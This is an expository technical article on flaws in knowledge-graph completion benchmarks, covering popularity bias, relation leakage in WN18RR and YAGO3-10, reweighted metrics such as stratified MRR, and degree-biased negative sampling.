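A popularity baseline ranks its answers by tail-relation degree. This degree also explains why one triple can produce both a trivial query and a nearly hopeless one. For a film with a dollar budget, the answer to the query for the currency has a count of 1,164. If the film has no other currency triple, the answer to the query for the film has a count of zero.

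The table doesn't prove that TuckER guesses by popularity. An entity that occurs 50 times with a relation gives the model more to learn from, and relations with such entities often have few plausible answers. Shomer and colleagues tested whether extra training data would help by creating artificial triples for answers with a low count. Their method, KG-Mixup, takes two training triples with the same tail, such as (Europe, has country, Germany) and (Belgium, borders, Germany), and blends their heads and their relations with a random weight λ:

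$$\tilde{\mathbf h}=\lambda\mathbf h_1+(1-\lambda)\mathbf h_2 \qquad \tilde{\mathbf r}=\lambda\mathbf r_1+(1-\lambda)\mathbf r_2 \qquad \tilde{\mathbf t}=\mathbf t$$

On FB15k-237, this raised TuckER's MRR for answers with a count of 1 to 9 from .147 to .156, and ConvE's from .124 to .139. These gains are much smaller than the gap to the common answers. Repeating the rare triples more often during training lowered ConvE's overall MRR from .330 to .305.

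In graphs with only one kind of link, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Topological Perspective on Demystifying GNN-Based Link Prediction Performance*, found no consistent rise in accuracy with degree on two large networks, and accuracy was often higher for nodes with very few links than for the rest. This seems to contradict the findings above, but they measured how well a model finds new neighbors for a given node, so the degree they studied is that of the known entity. Shomer and colleagues also found that this degree matters less.

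### Is skew what makes FB15k-237 hard?

A skew toward common answers raises scores, so it can't by itself explain why scores on FB15k-237 are low. Jiang and Deng (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms Behind Structural Influences on Link Prediction*, looked for the cause in the dataset's structure. They cut 60 connected pieces of varying size out of FB15k-237, starting each from an entity with many neighbors. They trained TransE, ComplEx and RotatE on every piece and checked which features of a piece were associated with a high MRR.

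They measured imbalance with the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. The index is half the average difference between two values, divided by the mean, so it is 0 when all values are equal. They applied it to the degrees of entities, the number of triples per relation, and the number of triples in each of four relation categories (one-to-one, one-to-many, many-to-one and many-to-many). If the categories held 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the triples, the index would be .45.

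| Feature of the piece | Correlation with MRR: TransE | ComplEx | RotatE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalance between relation categories | −.88 | −.78 | −.91 |
| Imbalance between entity degrees | +.64 | +.63 | +.64 |
| Imbalance between relation frequencies | −.25 | −.43 | −.16 |
| Number of strongly connected components | −.76 | −.64 | −.79 |

A strongly connected component is a group of entities that can all reach one another by following links in their given direction.

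The models scored higher on subsets with more unequal entity degrees, as expected if common entities make it easier to score well. The imbalance between relation categories was most strongly related to MRR. Many-to-many relations, such as those between actors and films, account for more than 70% of FB15k-237's triples, and the models predict them poorly. Jiang and Deng conclude that this imbalance limits scores more than the uneven frequency of relations does.

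The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The pieces differ in size, and ranking is easier with fewer candidates, so any feature that changes with size will also correlate with MRR. The comparison did not include size as a feature. The 60 pieces also come from one graph and start from its best-connected entities, so they probably overlap a good deal.

Rare relations can still be hard to learn, despite the weak result for relation frequency. *A Survey on Knowledge Graph Structure and Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Sardina, Kelleher and O'Sullivan, 2024) describes a 2017 experiment by Kotnis and colleagues on FB15k-237 and WN18RR. In that experiment, models learned rare relations much less reliably than common ones, whichever method supplied the false triples for training. Rare relations have few test triples, so a model can fail on them with little effect on its average score.

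### Changing the weights

If the average is the problem, one remedy is to weight the test queries differently. Mohamed, Parambath and colleagues (2020), in *Popularity Agnostic Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, start from the idea that a graph records popular things more completely than obscure ones. Suppose x really occurs in N true facts and the graph holds a share p of them. They assume that p grows with popularity as a power of N, so p is proportional to N^α. Nobody knows N, but the number of recorded facts, n, equals pN. Substituting n/p for N gives

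$$p\propto\left(\frac{n}{p}\right)^{\alpha}\;\Rightarrow\; p^{\alpha+1}\propto n^{\alpha}\;\Rightarrow\; p\propto n^{\beta},\quad \beta=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+1}$$

A recorded fact about an obscure entity then stands for more unrecorded ones than a fact about a famous entity does, so it should count for more. Each entity and relation gets the weight

$$w_x\propto\frac{1}{n_x^{\beta}}$$

with separate values β_e for entities and β_r for relations. Let q_t be the rank of the correct tail and q_h the rank of the correct head. The stratified MRR of one test triple is

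$$\text{strat-MRR}(h,r,t)=\frac{1}{w_h+w_t}\left(\frac{w_t}{q_t}+\frac{w_h}{q_h}\right)$$

A plain average over a relation's test triples gives strat-MRR_r, and the score for the dataset is the weighted average over relations:

$$\text{strat-MRR}=\frac{\sum_r w_r\,\text{strat-MRR}_r}{\sum_r w_r}$$

Stratified Hits@k replaces each reciprocal rank with 1 if the rank is at most k and 0 otherwise. With β_e = 0 and β_r = −1, a relation's weight is proportional to its frequency, which gives the ordinary metric. When both are 0, every relation counts equally. Positive values give more weight to rare entities and relations.

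The currency example shows how much the weights can change a triple's score. Suppose a film has 20 triples and the US dollar has 1,200, and a model ranks the dollar first in the tail query and the film 100th in the head query. With β_e = 0, the triple scores (1 + 0.01)/2 = .505. With β_e = 1, the dollar has a sixtieth of the film's weight, and the score falls to .026. With β_e = −1, the dollar has 60 times the film's weight, and the score rises to .984.

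Because the formula divides by w_h + w_t, the entity weights only change how a triple's credit is split between its two queries. Within a relation, a triple about two obscure entities therefore counts no more than one about two famous ones. In relations such as nationality, a higher β_e moves weight from finding the country to finding the person, and the score falls partly because the dataset doesn't list most of the correct people.

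Mohamed and colleagues reweight entities and relations separately because the parts of a triple usually differ in popularity. If the top 10% of entities and relations count as popular, about 80% of FB15k's triples contain both popular and unpopular parts.

Mohamed and colleagues tested TransE, DistMult, ComplEx and the related model HolE on FB15k and YAGO3-10, raising β_e and β_r from −1 to 1. On both datasets, every model's score fell as the weight moved towards rare entities. As it moved towards rare relations, scores on FB15k fell for every model except ComplEx, which improved. FB15k is a poor dataset for studying this, because ComplEx may do well on its rare relations simply by copying. They did not test the metrics on a cleaned dataset. They describe the metrics as unbiased estimates of the true scores, but that depends on the power law holding and on choosing the correct β, which cannot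 be observed. Plotting scores across the range of β, as they did, is more informative than picking a single value.

Moon's *How Sharp and Bias-Robust is a Model?* (2025) introduced PROBE, a metric with one setting for how severely to penalize a correct answer that isn't ranked first and another for how much weight to give rare answers. Moon, Kang and Ko's *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) extended the second setting to account for how often an entity occurs with the relation in question, which is close to the count that Shomer and colleagues found to matter. In an example from that paper, RotatE beat RNNLogic, a model that learns logical rules, in most groups of test triples sorted by popularity, yet RNNLogic had the higher overall MRR. RNNLogic's advantage must have come from a minority of groups with many test triples or very large margins.

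So the choice of weights can matter for some pairs of models, even though removing the easy queries barely changed the ranking of models on FB15k-237. The right weights depend on the use. Moon and colleagues point to drug research, where new facts about rare diseases are more valuable than further facts about well-studied ones. For filling in film currencies, the common answer, the dollar, is the best guess.

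### A predictor that uses only degree

Researchers who study graphs with a single kind of link, such as friendships, have found a related problem in their tests. They usually hide some of the links, draw an equal number of unlinked pairs at random, and check how well a method tells the two apart. The usual score is the AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true link scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, which is .5 for guessing.

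Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task*, show that this procedure gives the answer away. A node with k links appears k times in the list of links, so a random draw from that list is k times as likely to pick it as a node with one link. If p(k) is the share of nodes with degree k and ⟨k⟩ the average degree, the nodes in the true links have the distribution

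$$p_{\text{true}}(k)=\frac{k\,p(k)}{\langle k\rangle}$$

while the nodes in the false pairs simply follow p(k). High degree therefore marks a true link. A "null" predictor can exploit this by multiplying the two degrees, s = k_i k_j, and ignoring everything else about the graph.

They ran this predictor and 25 other methods on 90 graphs. It had an average AUC-ROC of .83 and came 13th, ahead of half of the methods, including several neural networks. It did best on the graphs with the most unequal degrees. If the logarithm of the degree is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, their formula for the predictor's AUC-ROC simplifies to Φ(σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. When σ = 0, all nodes have the same degree and the score is .5. The score rises to .84 at σ = 1 and .98 at σ = 2.

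Their correction changes how the false pairs are drawn:

1. Make a list in which each node appears as many times as it has links.
2. Draw two nodes from the list at random.
3. Keep the pair if the nodes are different and have no link, and draw again if not.
4. Repeat until there are as many false pairs as true links.

The false pairs now have about the same degrees as the true ones. The null predictor's average fell to .54, the lowest of the 26 methods. The ranking of the other methods also changed a lot. Among graph neural networks, GCN rose from 14th to second and GIN fell from ninth to 20th. The new ranking agreed better with a separate test in which each method picked the 50 most likely partners for every node from the whole graph.

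This result carries over to knowledge graphs only in part. Tests on FB15k-237 normally rank the correct answer against every entity, so there are no sampled false pairs to correct. The underlying mismatch remains, since an entity with many triples is the correct answer to many test queries but appears only once in each list of candidates. It also arises when embedding models are trained, because the false triples contain randomly chosen entities. But total degree is a cruder guide when there are many relations. For example, the United States has more triples than any other entity in FB15k, yet it is never the correct answer to a query about the currency of a film's budget.

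The correction also relies on the graph being sparse, so that two popular nodes usually have no link and can serve as a false pair. This assumption fails when one answer dominates. Almost every pair of a film and the US dollar is true, so the procedure would reject almost all such pairs, and the false pairs would still mostly match films with other currencies. A program that always answers "US dollar" would keep nearly all of its 97%.

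## WN18RR: symmetric relations left in, word senses left out

A popularity baseline does poorly on WN18RR, the cleaned variant of WN18, with an MRR of about .02 compared with .235 on FB15k-237. WN18RR still has some of WN18's test leakage, because about a third of its test triples have a reversed copy in the training set. It also covers only 37% of the WordNet senses that have its relations, and an audit from November 2026 tested whether adding the rest would change which model scores best.

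### One relation from each pair

Dettmers and colleagues created WN18RR by removing one relation from each of WN18's seven reverse pairs. For example, they kept hypernym and removed hyponym. This left 11 relations, 93,003 triples and all 40,943 entities.

| | WN18 | WN18RR | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 18 | 11 | 61% |
| Training triples | 141,442 | 86,835 | 61% |
| Validation triples | 5,000 | 3,034 | 61% |
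| Test triples | 5,000 | 3,134 | 63% |

The method used to build WN18RR can't remove symmetric relations. It looks for two relations that mirror each other and drops one, but a symmetric relation mirrors itself, so there is no second relation to drop. Dettmers and colleagues say they used the same procedure that Toutanova and Chen used for FB15k-237, and that it leaves some symmetric relations in place.

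That explanation is incomplete, because WN18RR also appears to have skipped the last step used to build FB15k-237. That step deleted every test triple whose two entities shared any link in training, so it would also have removed the mirrored triples of symmetric relations. WN18RR kept about the same share of WN18's test triples as of its training triples, while FB15k-237's test set shrank much more than its training set. Skipping the step had one advantage. In FB15k-237, a direct training link between two entities is evidence against an answer that pairs them, and WN18RR avoids this bias.

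### A third of the test set

Most of the remaining leak comes from "derivationally related form", which links senses of words that share a root but belong to different parts of speech. It accounts for just over 34% of the triples, second to hypernym at 40%. Akrami and colleagues give the example of "question" and "inquire", which the training set links in both directions.

They counted 30,933 training triples in the three relations they class as symmetric. Of these, 28,835 have their reverse in training too, and another 1,052 have it in the test set, so 33.6% of the test triples have their reverse in training. Li counts 1,086 such test triples, or 34.7%. The extra 34 probably belong to "also see", which may also explain the small difference between the counts for WN18. Of the 1,074 test triples for "derivationally related form", 1,011 have their reverse in training.

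The inverse model, which can only copy reversed triples, has an MRR of .35 on WN18RR, almost exactly this share. Its Hits@1, Hits@3 and Hits@10 are also .35. Its mean rank is 13,526, while a random guess among 40,943 entities has an average rank of about 20,500, so the model must have been guessing on about two thirds of the queries.

### Scores with and without the leak

Akrami and colleagues ran the same software on both datasets:

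| Model | MRR on WN18 | MRR on WN18RR | Fall | Hits@10 on WN18RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | .521 | .224 | 57% | 51.0% |
| DistMult | .759 | .371 | 51% | 47.5% |
| ComplEx | .902 | .398 | 56% | 47.4% |
| ConvE | .945 | .429 | 55% | 50.4% |
| TuckER | .950 | .451 | 53% | 50.2% |
| RotatE | .950 | .476 | 50% | 57.3% |
| AMIE (rules) | .940 | .357 | 62% | 35.6% |

The rule miner AMIE scores barely higher than the inverse model, so nearly all of its correct answers are probably copies. The embedding models score higher, but some of the differences between them come from training. Li re-ran DistMult with the tuned settings of Ruffinelli and colleagues and got an MRR of .450 to .455 over five runs, compared with .371 in the table.

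Rossi, Firmani and Merialdo also applied their test for easy queries to WN18RR. When they removed the queries that are easy because a relation is symmetric, ComplEx's MRR fell from .489 to .230. If the removed queries are the 34.7% that Li counted, ComplEx's MRR on them was about .97, and they account for more than two thirds of its MRR on the full test set.

Other models do almost as well on the symmetric part. *A Comprehensive Study on Knowledge Graph Embedding over Relational Patterns* (2023) tested seven models on it, and six had an MRR between .928 and .943. Removing that part from the overall scores would leave RotatE (.476 overall) with roughly .23 on the other queries and a well-trained DistMult (.452 overall) with roughly .20.

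Scores for single relations show the same split. The table compares ComplEx with STaR, a newer embedding model, on the four largest relations, using figures from *STaR* (2022):

| Relation | Share of triples | ComplEx | STaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| hypernym | 40.1% | .175 | .193 |
| derivationally related form | 34.2% | .959 | .956 |
| member meronym | 8.5% | .225 | .241 |
| has part | 5.6% | .230 | .247 |

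Models do badly on hypernym, the most common relation in WN18RR, which links a word sense to a more general one. *ExpressivE* (2022) reports an MRR of .162 for RotatE on this relation. The highest score it lists is .189, from the model it introduces.

The STaR paper credits the model's gains to its ability to represent chains in which the order of two relations matters. For example, going from a sense to a related form and then to a more general sense leads somewhere different from taking the two steps in reverse. Handling such chains is closer to reasoning than copying a reversed triple is, but it has little effect on the overall score. A 10% improvement on hypernym raises the overall MRR by only about .007, and the whole gain on these four relations adds less than .01.

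A model can also lose far more by failing to copy. On the symmetric part, TransE has an MRR of .431 and a Hits@1 of 0, because its near-zero relation vectors keep the correct answer out of first place, as they do on WN18. When the 2023 study adjusted TransE's scores to account for symmetry, its MRR on these triples rose to .833. That alone would lift its overall MRR from .224 to about .36, close to DistMult's .371 in the comparison above, so much of TransE's deficit on WN18RR comes from failing to copy.

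### Entities that never occur in training

Rossi and colleagues report that 212 entities in the test set never occur in the training set, so about 6.7% of the test triples cannot be predicted sensibly. Li finds 209 such entities in 210 test triples, also 6.7% of the test set.

The cleaning probably created most of these cases. Suppose a rare sense has just one link in WordNet, to a more general sense. WN18 holds this link twice, as a hypernym triple and a hyponym triple. If the random split put the hypernym triple in the test set and the hyponym triple in training, deleting the hyponym relation removes the only training triple about the rare sense. A model could easily answer the test question on WN18 but has no way to learn the answer on WN18RR.

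There are enough of these triples to affect comparisons. If a model gets none of these queries right, removing them divides its score by .933, so an MRR of .45 becomes .48. That gain is a little larger than the difference between TuckER and RotatE in Akrami and colleagues' table. The effect on mean rank is larger still, since random guesses on 6.7% of the triples would add about 1,370 to it, or 40% of RotatE's mean rank of 3,360.

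Researchers have handled these entities in different ways. *Interpretable and Compositional Relation Learning by Joint Training with an Autoencoder* (2018) replaces an unknown head with the most frequent head of the same relation and represents an unknown correct answer with a vector of zeros. It also reports scores with all affected triples removed. Demir and Ngonga Ngomo (2021), in *Out-of-Vocabulary Entities in Link Prediction*, released corrected versions of the datasets without such entities. Scores on a corrected version are not comparable with scores on the original, so a paper that quotes older results has to state which version it used.

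### The senses that WN18 left out

WN18RR inherited its entities from WN18, which excludes rare ones. Li tested whether this exclusion affects which model ranks higher, as part of an audit of ten widely used benchmarks. Seven of the ten exclude between 20% and 99.97% of the population they come from. For most of them, the effect is hard to measure. The 2013 Freebase snapshot behind FB15k-237, for example, is no longer distributed. But WordNet 3.0 is public, so Li could recover everything that WN18RR lacks.

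Li defined the target population as every WordNet sense that has at least one triple in WN18RR's 11 relations. Of these 112,199 senses, WN18RR covers 41,105 and leaves out 71,094 (63%). It excludes 93% of the adjectives, 90% of the adverbs, 61% of the nouns and 43% of the verbs. The excluded senses are also rarer, with a median of two training triples, compared with four for the included senses.

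The audit also found two problems in how WN18 was built. First, the rule its creators described doesn't reproduce its list of entities. The two lists have a Jaccard similarity (the number of entities they share divided by the number in either) of .149, and the best simple rule Li could find reached .595. Second, WordNet identifies a sense by a number and a part of speech, but WN18 kept only the number. As a result, 161 of WN18RR's entities merge two or three unrelated senses, such as a noun and a verb, so its 40,943 entities represent 41,105 senses.

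### How the audit compared models

Li trained TransE, ConvE, DistMult, RESCAL and ComplEx five times each on a larger graph, made of WN18RR's training triples and nearly all the other WordNet triples in the target population. A popularity baseline was the sixth method, giving 15 pairs of methods to compare. Li then ran each method on WN18RR's test queries twice, first with only the kept senses as candidates and then with the excluded senses added. The trained models and queries stayed the same, so only the list of candidates could change the result.

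The main measure was the AUC of each query, which is the share of wrong candidates that score lower than the correct answer. With s(v) as the score of candidate v, p as the correct answer and S as the set of wrong candidates,

$$\text{AUC}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{v\in S}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s(v)<s(p)]+\tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[s(v)=s(p)]\Big)$$

The symbol **1**[…] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't, so a tie counts as half. If 200 out of 10,000 wrong candidates outscore the correct answer, the AUC is a high .98, but the correct answer ranks 201st and its reciprocal rank is only .005.

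AUC has a useful property here. Let O be the kept candidates, U the excluded ones, and W the share of all candidates that are in U. Since the AUC is an average over candidates, the value for the full list is a weighted mix of the two parts:

$$\text{AUC}(O\cup U)=(1-W)\,\text{AUC}(O)+W\,\text{AUC}(U)$$

The same holds for the difference between two models. If Δ_O is one model's lead over another on the kept candidates and Δ_U its lead on the excluded ones, then

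$$\Delta_{\text{all}}=\Delta_O+W(\Delta_U-\Delta_O)$$

If W varies between queries, averaging over them adds a small correction, but it is less than a millionth for the two models discussed below. The models therefore swap order only if the lead shifts in the opposite direction by more than |Δ_O|/W. On WN18RR, W averages .634.

MRR does not mix in this way, and Li proves it with a small example. The table shows how many wrong candidates outscore the correct answer in each of two queries:

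| | Query 1 | Query 2 | MRR, kept only | MRR, excluded only | MRR, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 kept, 1 excluded | 1 kept, 0 excluded | .75 | .75 | .50 |
| Model B | 0 kept, 0 excluded | 2 kept, 2 excluded | .67 | .67 | .60 |

Model A is ahead on both parts of the list but behind on the whole list. In general, MRR on a benchmark, or even on both parts separately, does not determine which model would win on the full population.

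### One reversal in 15

The results for the six methods were as follows. The AUC over all candidates comes from applying the mixing formula to Li's figures.

| Model | AUC, kept senses | AUC, all senses | MRR, kept senses | Change in MRR with all senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | .970 | .972 | .238 | −.013 |
| ComplEx | .918 | .919 | .486 | −.010 |
| DistMult | .904 | .901 | .458 | −.012 |
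| ConvE | .898 | .911 | .443 | −.006 |
| RESCAL | .876 | .865 | .469 | −.007 |
| Popularity baseline | .620 | .672 | .022 | −.000 |

DistMult led ConvE by .0057 in AUC on the kept senses, but ConvE led by .0104 when the excluded senses were added. The shift between the two parts was .0253, well above the .0090 needed for a reversal. This was the only one of the 15 pairs to change order under Li's criterion, which requires the 95% intervals for both differences to exclude zero.

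The reversal does not extend to MRR, the measure researchers in this field usually report. DistMult's MRR is higher than ConvE's by .0146 on the kept senses and .0087 on all senses, and the five embedding models keep the same order on both. In about half of the queries, at least one excluded sense outranks the correct answer, yet no model's MRR falls by more than .014. This is probably because most of these answers already ranked far down the list, where extra competitors barely change the reciprocal rank.

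The reversal also depends on how many rare senses the population includes. When Li reweighted the excluded candidates so that their degrees matched those of the kept ones, DistMult led by .0034, with an interval from .0082 in its favor to .0014 in ConvE's, so it is no longer clear which model is better. In separate checks, the reversal held when Li allowed only candidates of the right part of speech, and when Li left out the 35% of test queries with a reversed copy in training.

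The choice of metric made a bigger difference than the missing senses. On the kept senses alone, the method with the better AUC has the worse MRR in six of the 15 pairs. TransE has the best AUC of any method and the worst MRR of the five embedding models.

Even the one reversal is uncertain. DistMult's lead on the kept senses has an interval from .0011 to .0103, which only just excludes zero, and Li did not correct the intervals for making 15 comparisons. A standard correction would make the interval about 50% wider, enough to include zero. The lead was also clear in only two of the five training runs, whereas ConvE's lead on the full list was clear in all five. The safer reading is that ConvE has a better AUC on the full list and that the two models are nearly level on the benchmark. Li fixed the analysis plan before training any model on the larger graph, but recorded it in an internal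 document rather than a public registry.

Li trained NBFNet, a neural network that scores a candidate by combining the paths that lead to it, only on WN18RR, because Li estimated that a single training run on the larger graph would take 50 to 56 hours on a graphics processor. The trained model then used the larger graph when answering. It had the highest MRR of any model, .567 with only the kept senses as candidates, but also the largest drop, .021, when the excluded senses were added to the candidate list.

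These results all concern queries about senses in WN18RR. Li also tested the models on 3,134 held-out triples containing at least one sense that WN18RR excludes. The full WordNet graph also has symmetric relations, so this test had the same leak as before, and 57% of its queries had their reverse in training. ComplEx's MRR was .64 overall, but over .99 on those queries and about .16 on the rest.

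## YAGO3-10: a dataset that passed the wrong check

Dettmers and colleagues advised researchers to stop using FB15k and WN18 and recommended FB15k-237, WN18RR and YAGO3-10 instead. They had tested each of these with their inverse model, which can only copy reversed triples, and it had an MRR of just .01 on YAGO3-10. But more than half of the test triples in YAGO3-10 have a copy in training, which the inverse model can't find because the copy runs in the same direction as the test triple.

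### Two relations with most of the triples

YAGO is a knowledge graph derived from Wikipedia and WordNet, and YAGO3 is its multilingual extension. YAGO3-10 keeps only entities with at least ten relations in YAGO3. It has 123,182 entities and 37 relations. Its training set has 1,079,040 triples, more than twice as many as FB15k's, and its validation and test sets have 5,000 triples each.

Two relations account for most of the training triples in YAGO3-10. *Rule Induction in Knowledge Graphs Using Linear Programming* (2021) counts 373,783 triples for "is affiliated to" (35%) and 321,024 for "plays for" (30%), and most of these link athletes to their clubs. Dettmers and colleagues gave a misleading description, repeated in later papers, when they wrote that most of the triples give attributes of people, such as citizenship, gender and profession.

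The two relations also link mostly the same pairs. Akrami and colleagues found that 75% of the pairs in "is affiliated to" also occur in "plays for", and 87% of those in "plays for" also occur in "is affiliated to". As a result, 557,696 training triples (52%) have a duplicate in the training set, as do 2,561 of the 5,000 test triples. Rossi and colleagues used their own definition of an implied relation and found almost the same number, 5,124 of the 10,000 test queries, or 2,562 triples.

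### Why the inverse model missed the duplicates

One test triple is (Pablo Bonells, is affiliated to, Club Celaya), and the training set contains (Pablo Bonells, plays for, Club Celaya). The inverse model looks for a triple from Club Celaya to Pablo Bonells, finds none, and so gives the correct answer a random rank. Its mean rank on YAGO3-10 is 59,448, close to the roughly 61,600 expected from guessing. Its few correct answers probably come from three symmetric relations, "has neighbor", "is connected to" and "is married to", which have 118 test triples with a reversed copy in training.

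A version of the inverse model that looked for overlap in the same direction would probably have missed the problem too. The inverse model's threshold for matching two relations on YAGO3-10 is about 98%, but the overlaps are only 75% and 87%. That threshold suits relations that mirror each other perfectly, not ones that overlap heavily but incompletely.

Even the 80% threshold that Akrami and colleagues set for duplicates in FB15k would exclude this pair, because one of the two overlaps is only 75%. They treat the relations as near-duplicates anyway, and their copying rule must have used a looser criterion on this dataset to score as highly as it did.

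### The copying rule against the embedding models

Akrami and colleagues compared their rule with the rule miner AMIE and six embedding models. For models that they ran with two programs, the table shows the better result:

| Method | Hits@1 | Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|
| RotatE | 40.5% | 67.4% |
| TransE | 40.7% | 67.9% |
| TuckER | 40.7% | 66.1% |
| DistMult | 42.4% | 66.0% |
| ComplEx | 44.9% | 67.8% |
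| ConvE | 46.2% | 68.6% |
| Copying rule | 51.6% | not reported |
| AMIE (rules) | 55.8% | 58.0% |

The simple rule has a higher Hits@1 than every embedding model, but its score looks too high. The score almost exactly equals the share of test triples with a duplicate in training (51.2%), so the calculation must have ranked nearly every copy first, although many copies would tie in a real ranking.

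Suppose the query is (?, is affiliated to, Club Celaya). The rule proposes everyone who plays for the club, all with the same score. The filter removes the other players that the dataset lists as affiliated, but about 13% of "plays for" pairs have no matching "is affiliated to" triple. If the club has 100 players, about 13 of them stay in the list alongside the correct answer, which has a one-in-14 chance of coming first. Predicting the club from the player is easier, because a player has only a few clubs.

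*Rule Induction in Knowledge Graphs Using Linear Programming* reports scores with such ties broken at random. The rule that anyone who plays for a club is affiliated to it has an MRR of .463 on the test triples for "is affiliated to". The reverse rule has an MRR of .504 on those for "plays for". Hits@1 can't exceed MRR, so neither rule ranks the correct answer first more than about half the time. On the same two relations, RotatE has a Hits@1 of 50.4% and an MRR of .612, so copying alone doesn't beat the embedding models when ties are broken at random. AMIE's lead may also be partly due to ties, since its Hits@10 is barely higher than its Hits@1.

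Some of the remaining accuracy comes from teammates' affiliations. In the same paper, adding the rule that people who share one club often share another raised MRR on "is affiliated to" from .463 to .582. For example, Bonells and Salvador Luis Reyes were both affiliated with Club León. If Reyes was also affiliated with Club Celaya, the rule proposes Celaya for Bonells. This is a real prediction from indirect evidence, but the copying makes it hard to see in the overall score.

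### What remains without the copies

RotatE's MRR is .612 on the two large relations and .304 on the other 35. Since the two large relations make up about 63% of the test set, they account for more than three quarters of RotatE's overall MRR of .499.

Rossi and colleagues also dropped the bias-prone queries from this dataset, as they had on FB15k-237. This removed 54.1% of the queries, nearly all because of the duplicate relations. The last column gives the approximate MRR on the dropped queries, calculated from the other figures.

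| Model | MRR, all queries | MRR, without bias-prone queries | MRR, dropped queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComplEx | .577 | .265 | .84 |
| AnyBURL (rules) | .560 | .238 | .83 |
| TuckER | .544 | .225 | .81 |
| TransE | .501 | .172 | .78 |

TransE's Hits@1 falls from .406 to .083. The four models keep the same order, as they did on FB15k-237, but the gap between ComplEx and TransE widens from .076 to .093. The easy queries in this dataset partly hid the differences between models.

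### The cleaned version, YAGO3-10-DR

Akrami and colleagues made a cleaned variant in three steps:

1. Remove the relation "plays for" entirely.
2. For the three symmetric relations, keep only one triple of each mirrored pair in training.
3. Delete validation and test triples of the symmetric relations if their two entities share any link in training.

| | YAGO3-10 | YAGO3-10-DR |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | 123,182 | 122,837 |
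| Relations | 37 | 36 |
| Training triples | 1,079,040 | 732,556 |
| Validation triples | 5,000 | 3,390 |
| Test triples | 5,000 | 3,359 |

They then trained the embedding models again on the new dataset:

| Model | MRR on YAGO3-10 | MRR on YAGO3-10-DR | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvE | .542 | .204 | 62% |
| ComplEx | .530 | .201 | 62% |
| DistMult | .510 | .192 | 62% |
| TransE | .504 | .190 | 62% |
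| RotatE | .499 | .214 | 57% |
| TuckER | .496 | .207 | 58% |

RotatE and TuckER, the two lowest-scoring models on YAGO3-10, are the two best on the cleaned version, YAGO3-10-DR. Only .024 separates the best and worst models, though, and the study reused the developers' settings instead of retuning the models. The results include no score for AMIE or the copying rule on YAGO3-10-DR, so they don't show how well rules do without the duplicates.

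The cleaning also made the dataset more lopsided. With "plays for" gone, "is affiliated to" makes up 51% of the training triples, up from 35%, and probably about half of the test triples. It is also now hard to predict. If RotatE did about as well on the other relations as before the cleaning, its MRR on "is affiliated to" would have to be only about .12 to .16. A score on YAGO3-10-DR therefore largely measures how well a model guesses a person's clubs from their other clubs, their teammates and a few personal details.

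Step 2 has a side effect on filtered ranking. If it keeps (France, has neighbor, Spain) and drops (Spain, has neighbor, France), then in a test query for another neighbor of Spain, France stays in the list as a wrong answer, because the dataset no longer contains the triple that would filter it out. A model that has learned that the relation is symmetric loses points for ranking France highly. This affects only the three symmetric relations, so it can't explain the large fall in scores.

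### Is it leakage if the inference is sound?

Everyone who plays for a club is affiliated with it, so predicting "is affiliated to" from "plays for" is correct reasoning. Akrami and colleagues accept that "is affiliated to" includes "plays for" in the real world. By their definition, using this inclusion is leakage only if the evidence would be missing in real use, as with Freebase's reverse triples. In YAGO, by contrast, about 42,000 of the "plays for" pairs in training have no matching "is affiliated to" triple. The random split caused few of these gaps because it held out only 1% of the triples. Someone completing YAGO would therefore find these gaps and have the evidence to fill them.

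Inferring "plays for" from "is affiliated to" is less reliable. About 95,000 "is affiliated to" pairs have no matching "plays for" triple, and some people are affiliated with a political party. *Temporal Fact Reasoning over Hyper-Relational Knowledge Graphs* (2023) found that "is affiliated to" meant political affiliation in another extract from YAGO, and translated it as "member of political party". Each duplicated pair contributes one triple to each relation, so a random split should put about equal numbers of both in the test set. Of the 2,561 test triples with a duplicate, about half should therefore follow from a sound rule and half from one that only usually holds.

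Kim and Kim distinguish universal patterns, which hold wherever their condition is met, from local ones, which hold only in some cases. An embedding model can easily confuse the two. Kim and Kim trace the confusion to scoring formulas in which a pattern depends only on the relations' parameters and not on the entities. In TransE, for example, the simplest way to copy facts from "plays for" to "is affiliated to" is to give the two relations nearly the same vector. But then the model also predicts that a politician affiliated with a party "plays for" it. This mistake barely lowers the benchmark score, because the test queries about "plays for" come from true facts about players and their teams.

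So the evidence is legitimate for about half of the duplicated triples, and it is reasonable to want a model to use it. But these triples are still poor test questions, because a single rule in YAGO's schema that "plays for" implies "is affiliated to" would fill all 42,000 gaps without any training. Learning that rule shows little about how well a model handles the other 35 relations. Reporting the two relations separately, as Akrami and colleagues did for RotatE, would keep this valid inference in the benchmark without letting it dominate the average. Deleting "plays for" discards the more precise relation and keeps the vaguer one.

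### Which version researchers use

Akrami and colleagues recommended YAGO3-10-DR as a replacement for YAGO3-10 in 2020, but few researchers seem to have adopted it. *Efficient Relational Context Perception for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2025), *DuetGraph* (2025) and *Optimal Embedding Guided Negative Sample Generation for Knowledge Graph Link Prediction* (2025) all use the original. The last explains that FB15k-237 replaced FB15k because of FB15k's inverse relations, but it presents YAGO3-10 alongside FB15k-237 as a standard dataset.

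Shan and Luo (2026), in *Recipe-Controlled Decoder Audit for Structural Knowledge-Graph Completion*, also used the original dataset and trained ComplEx to an MRR of .697, which is .110 above an earlier published result for the same model. They link most of the gain to a different training objective (.040) and a different optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the embeddings (.060). They cite the 2020 study by Akrami and colleagues, but as evidence that training settings matter. They notice that "plays for" and "is affiliated to" cover about 60% of the test triples and score highly, and they warn that the result reflects a good fit to the dense part of the graph.

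The newer training improved more than copying. Even if their ComplEx had ranked the correct answer first for every test triple with a duplicate, it would have needed an MRR of about .38 on the rest to reach .697. The ComplEx that Rossi and colleagues tested scored .307 on the rest. The overall score doesn't show how much the newer training improved these harder predictions.

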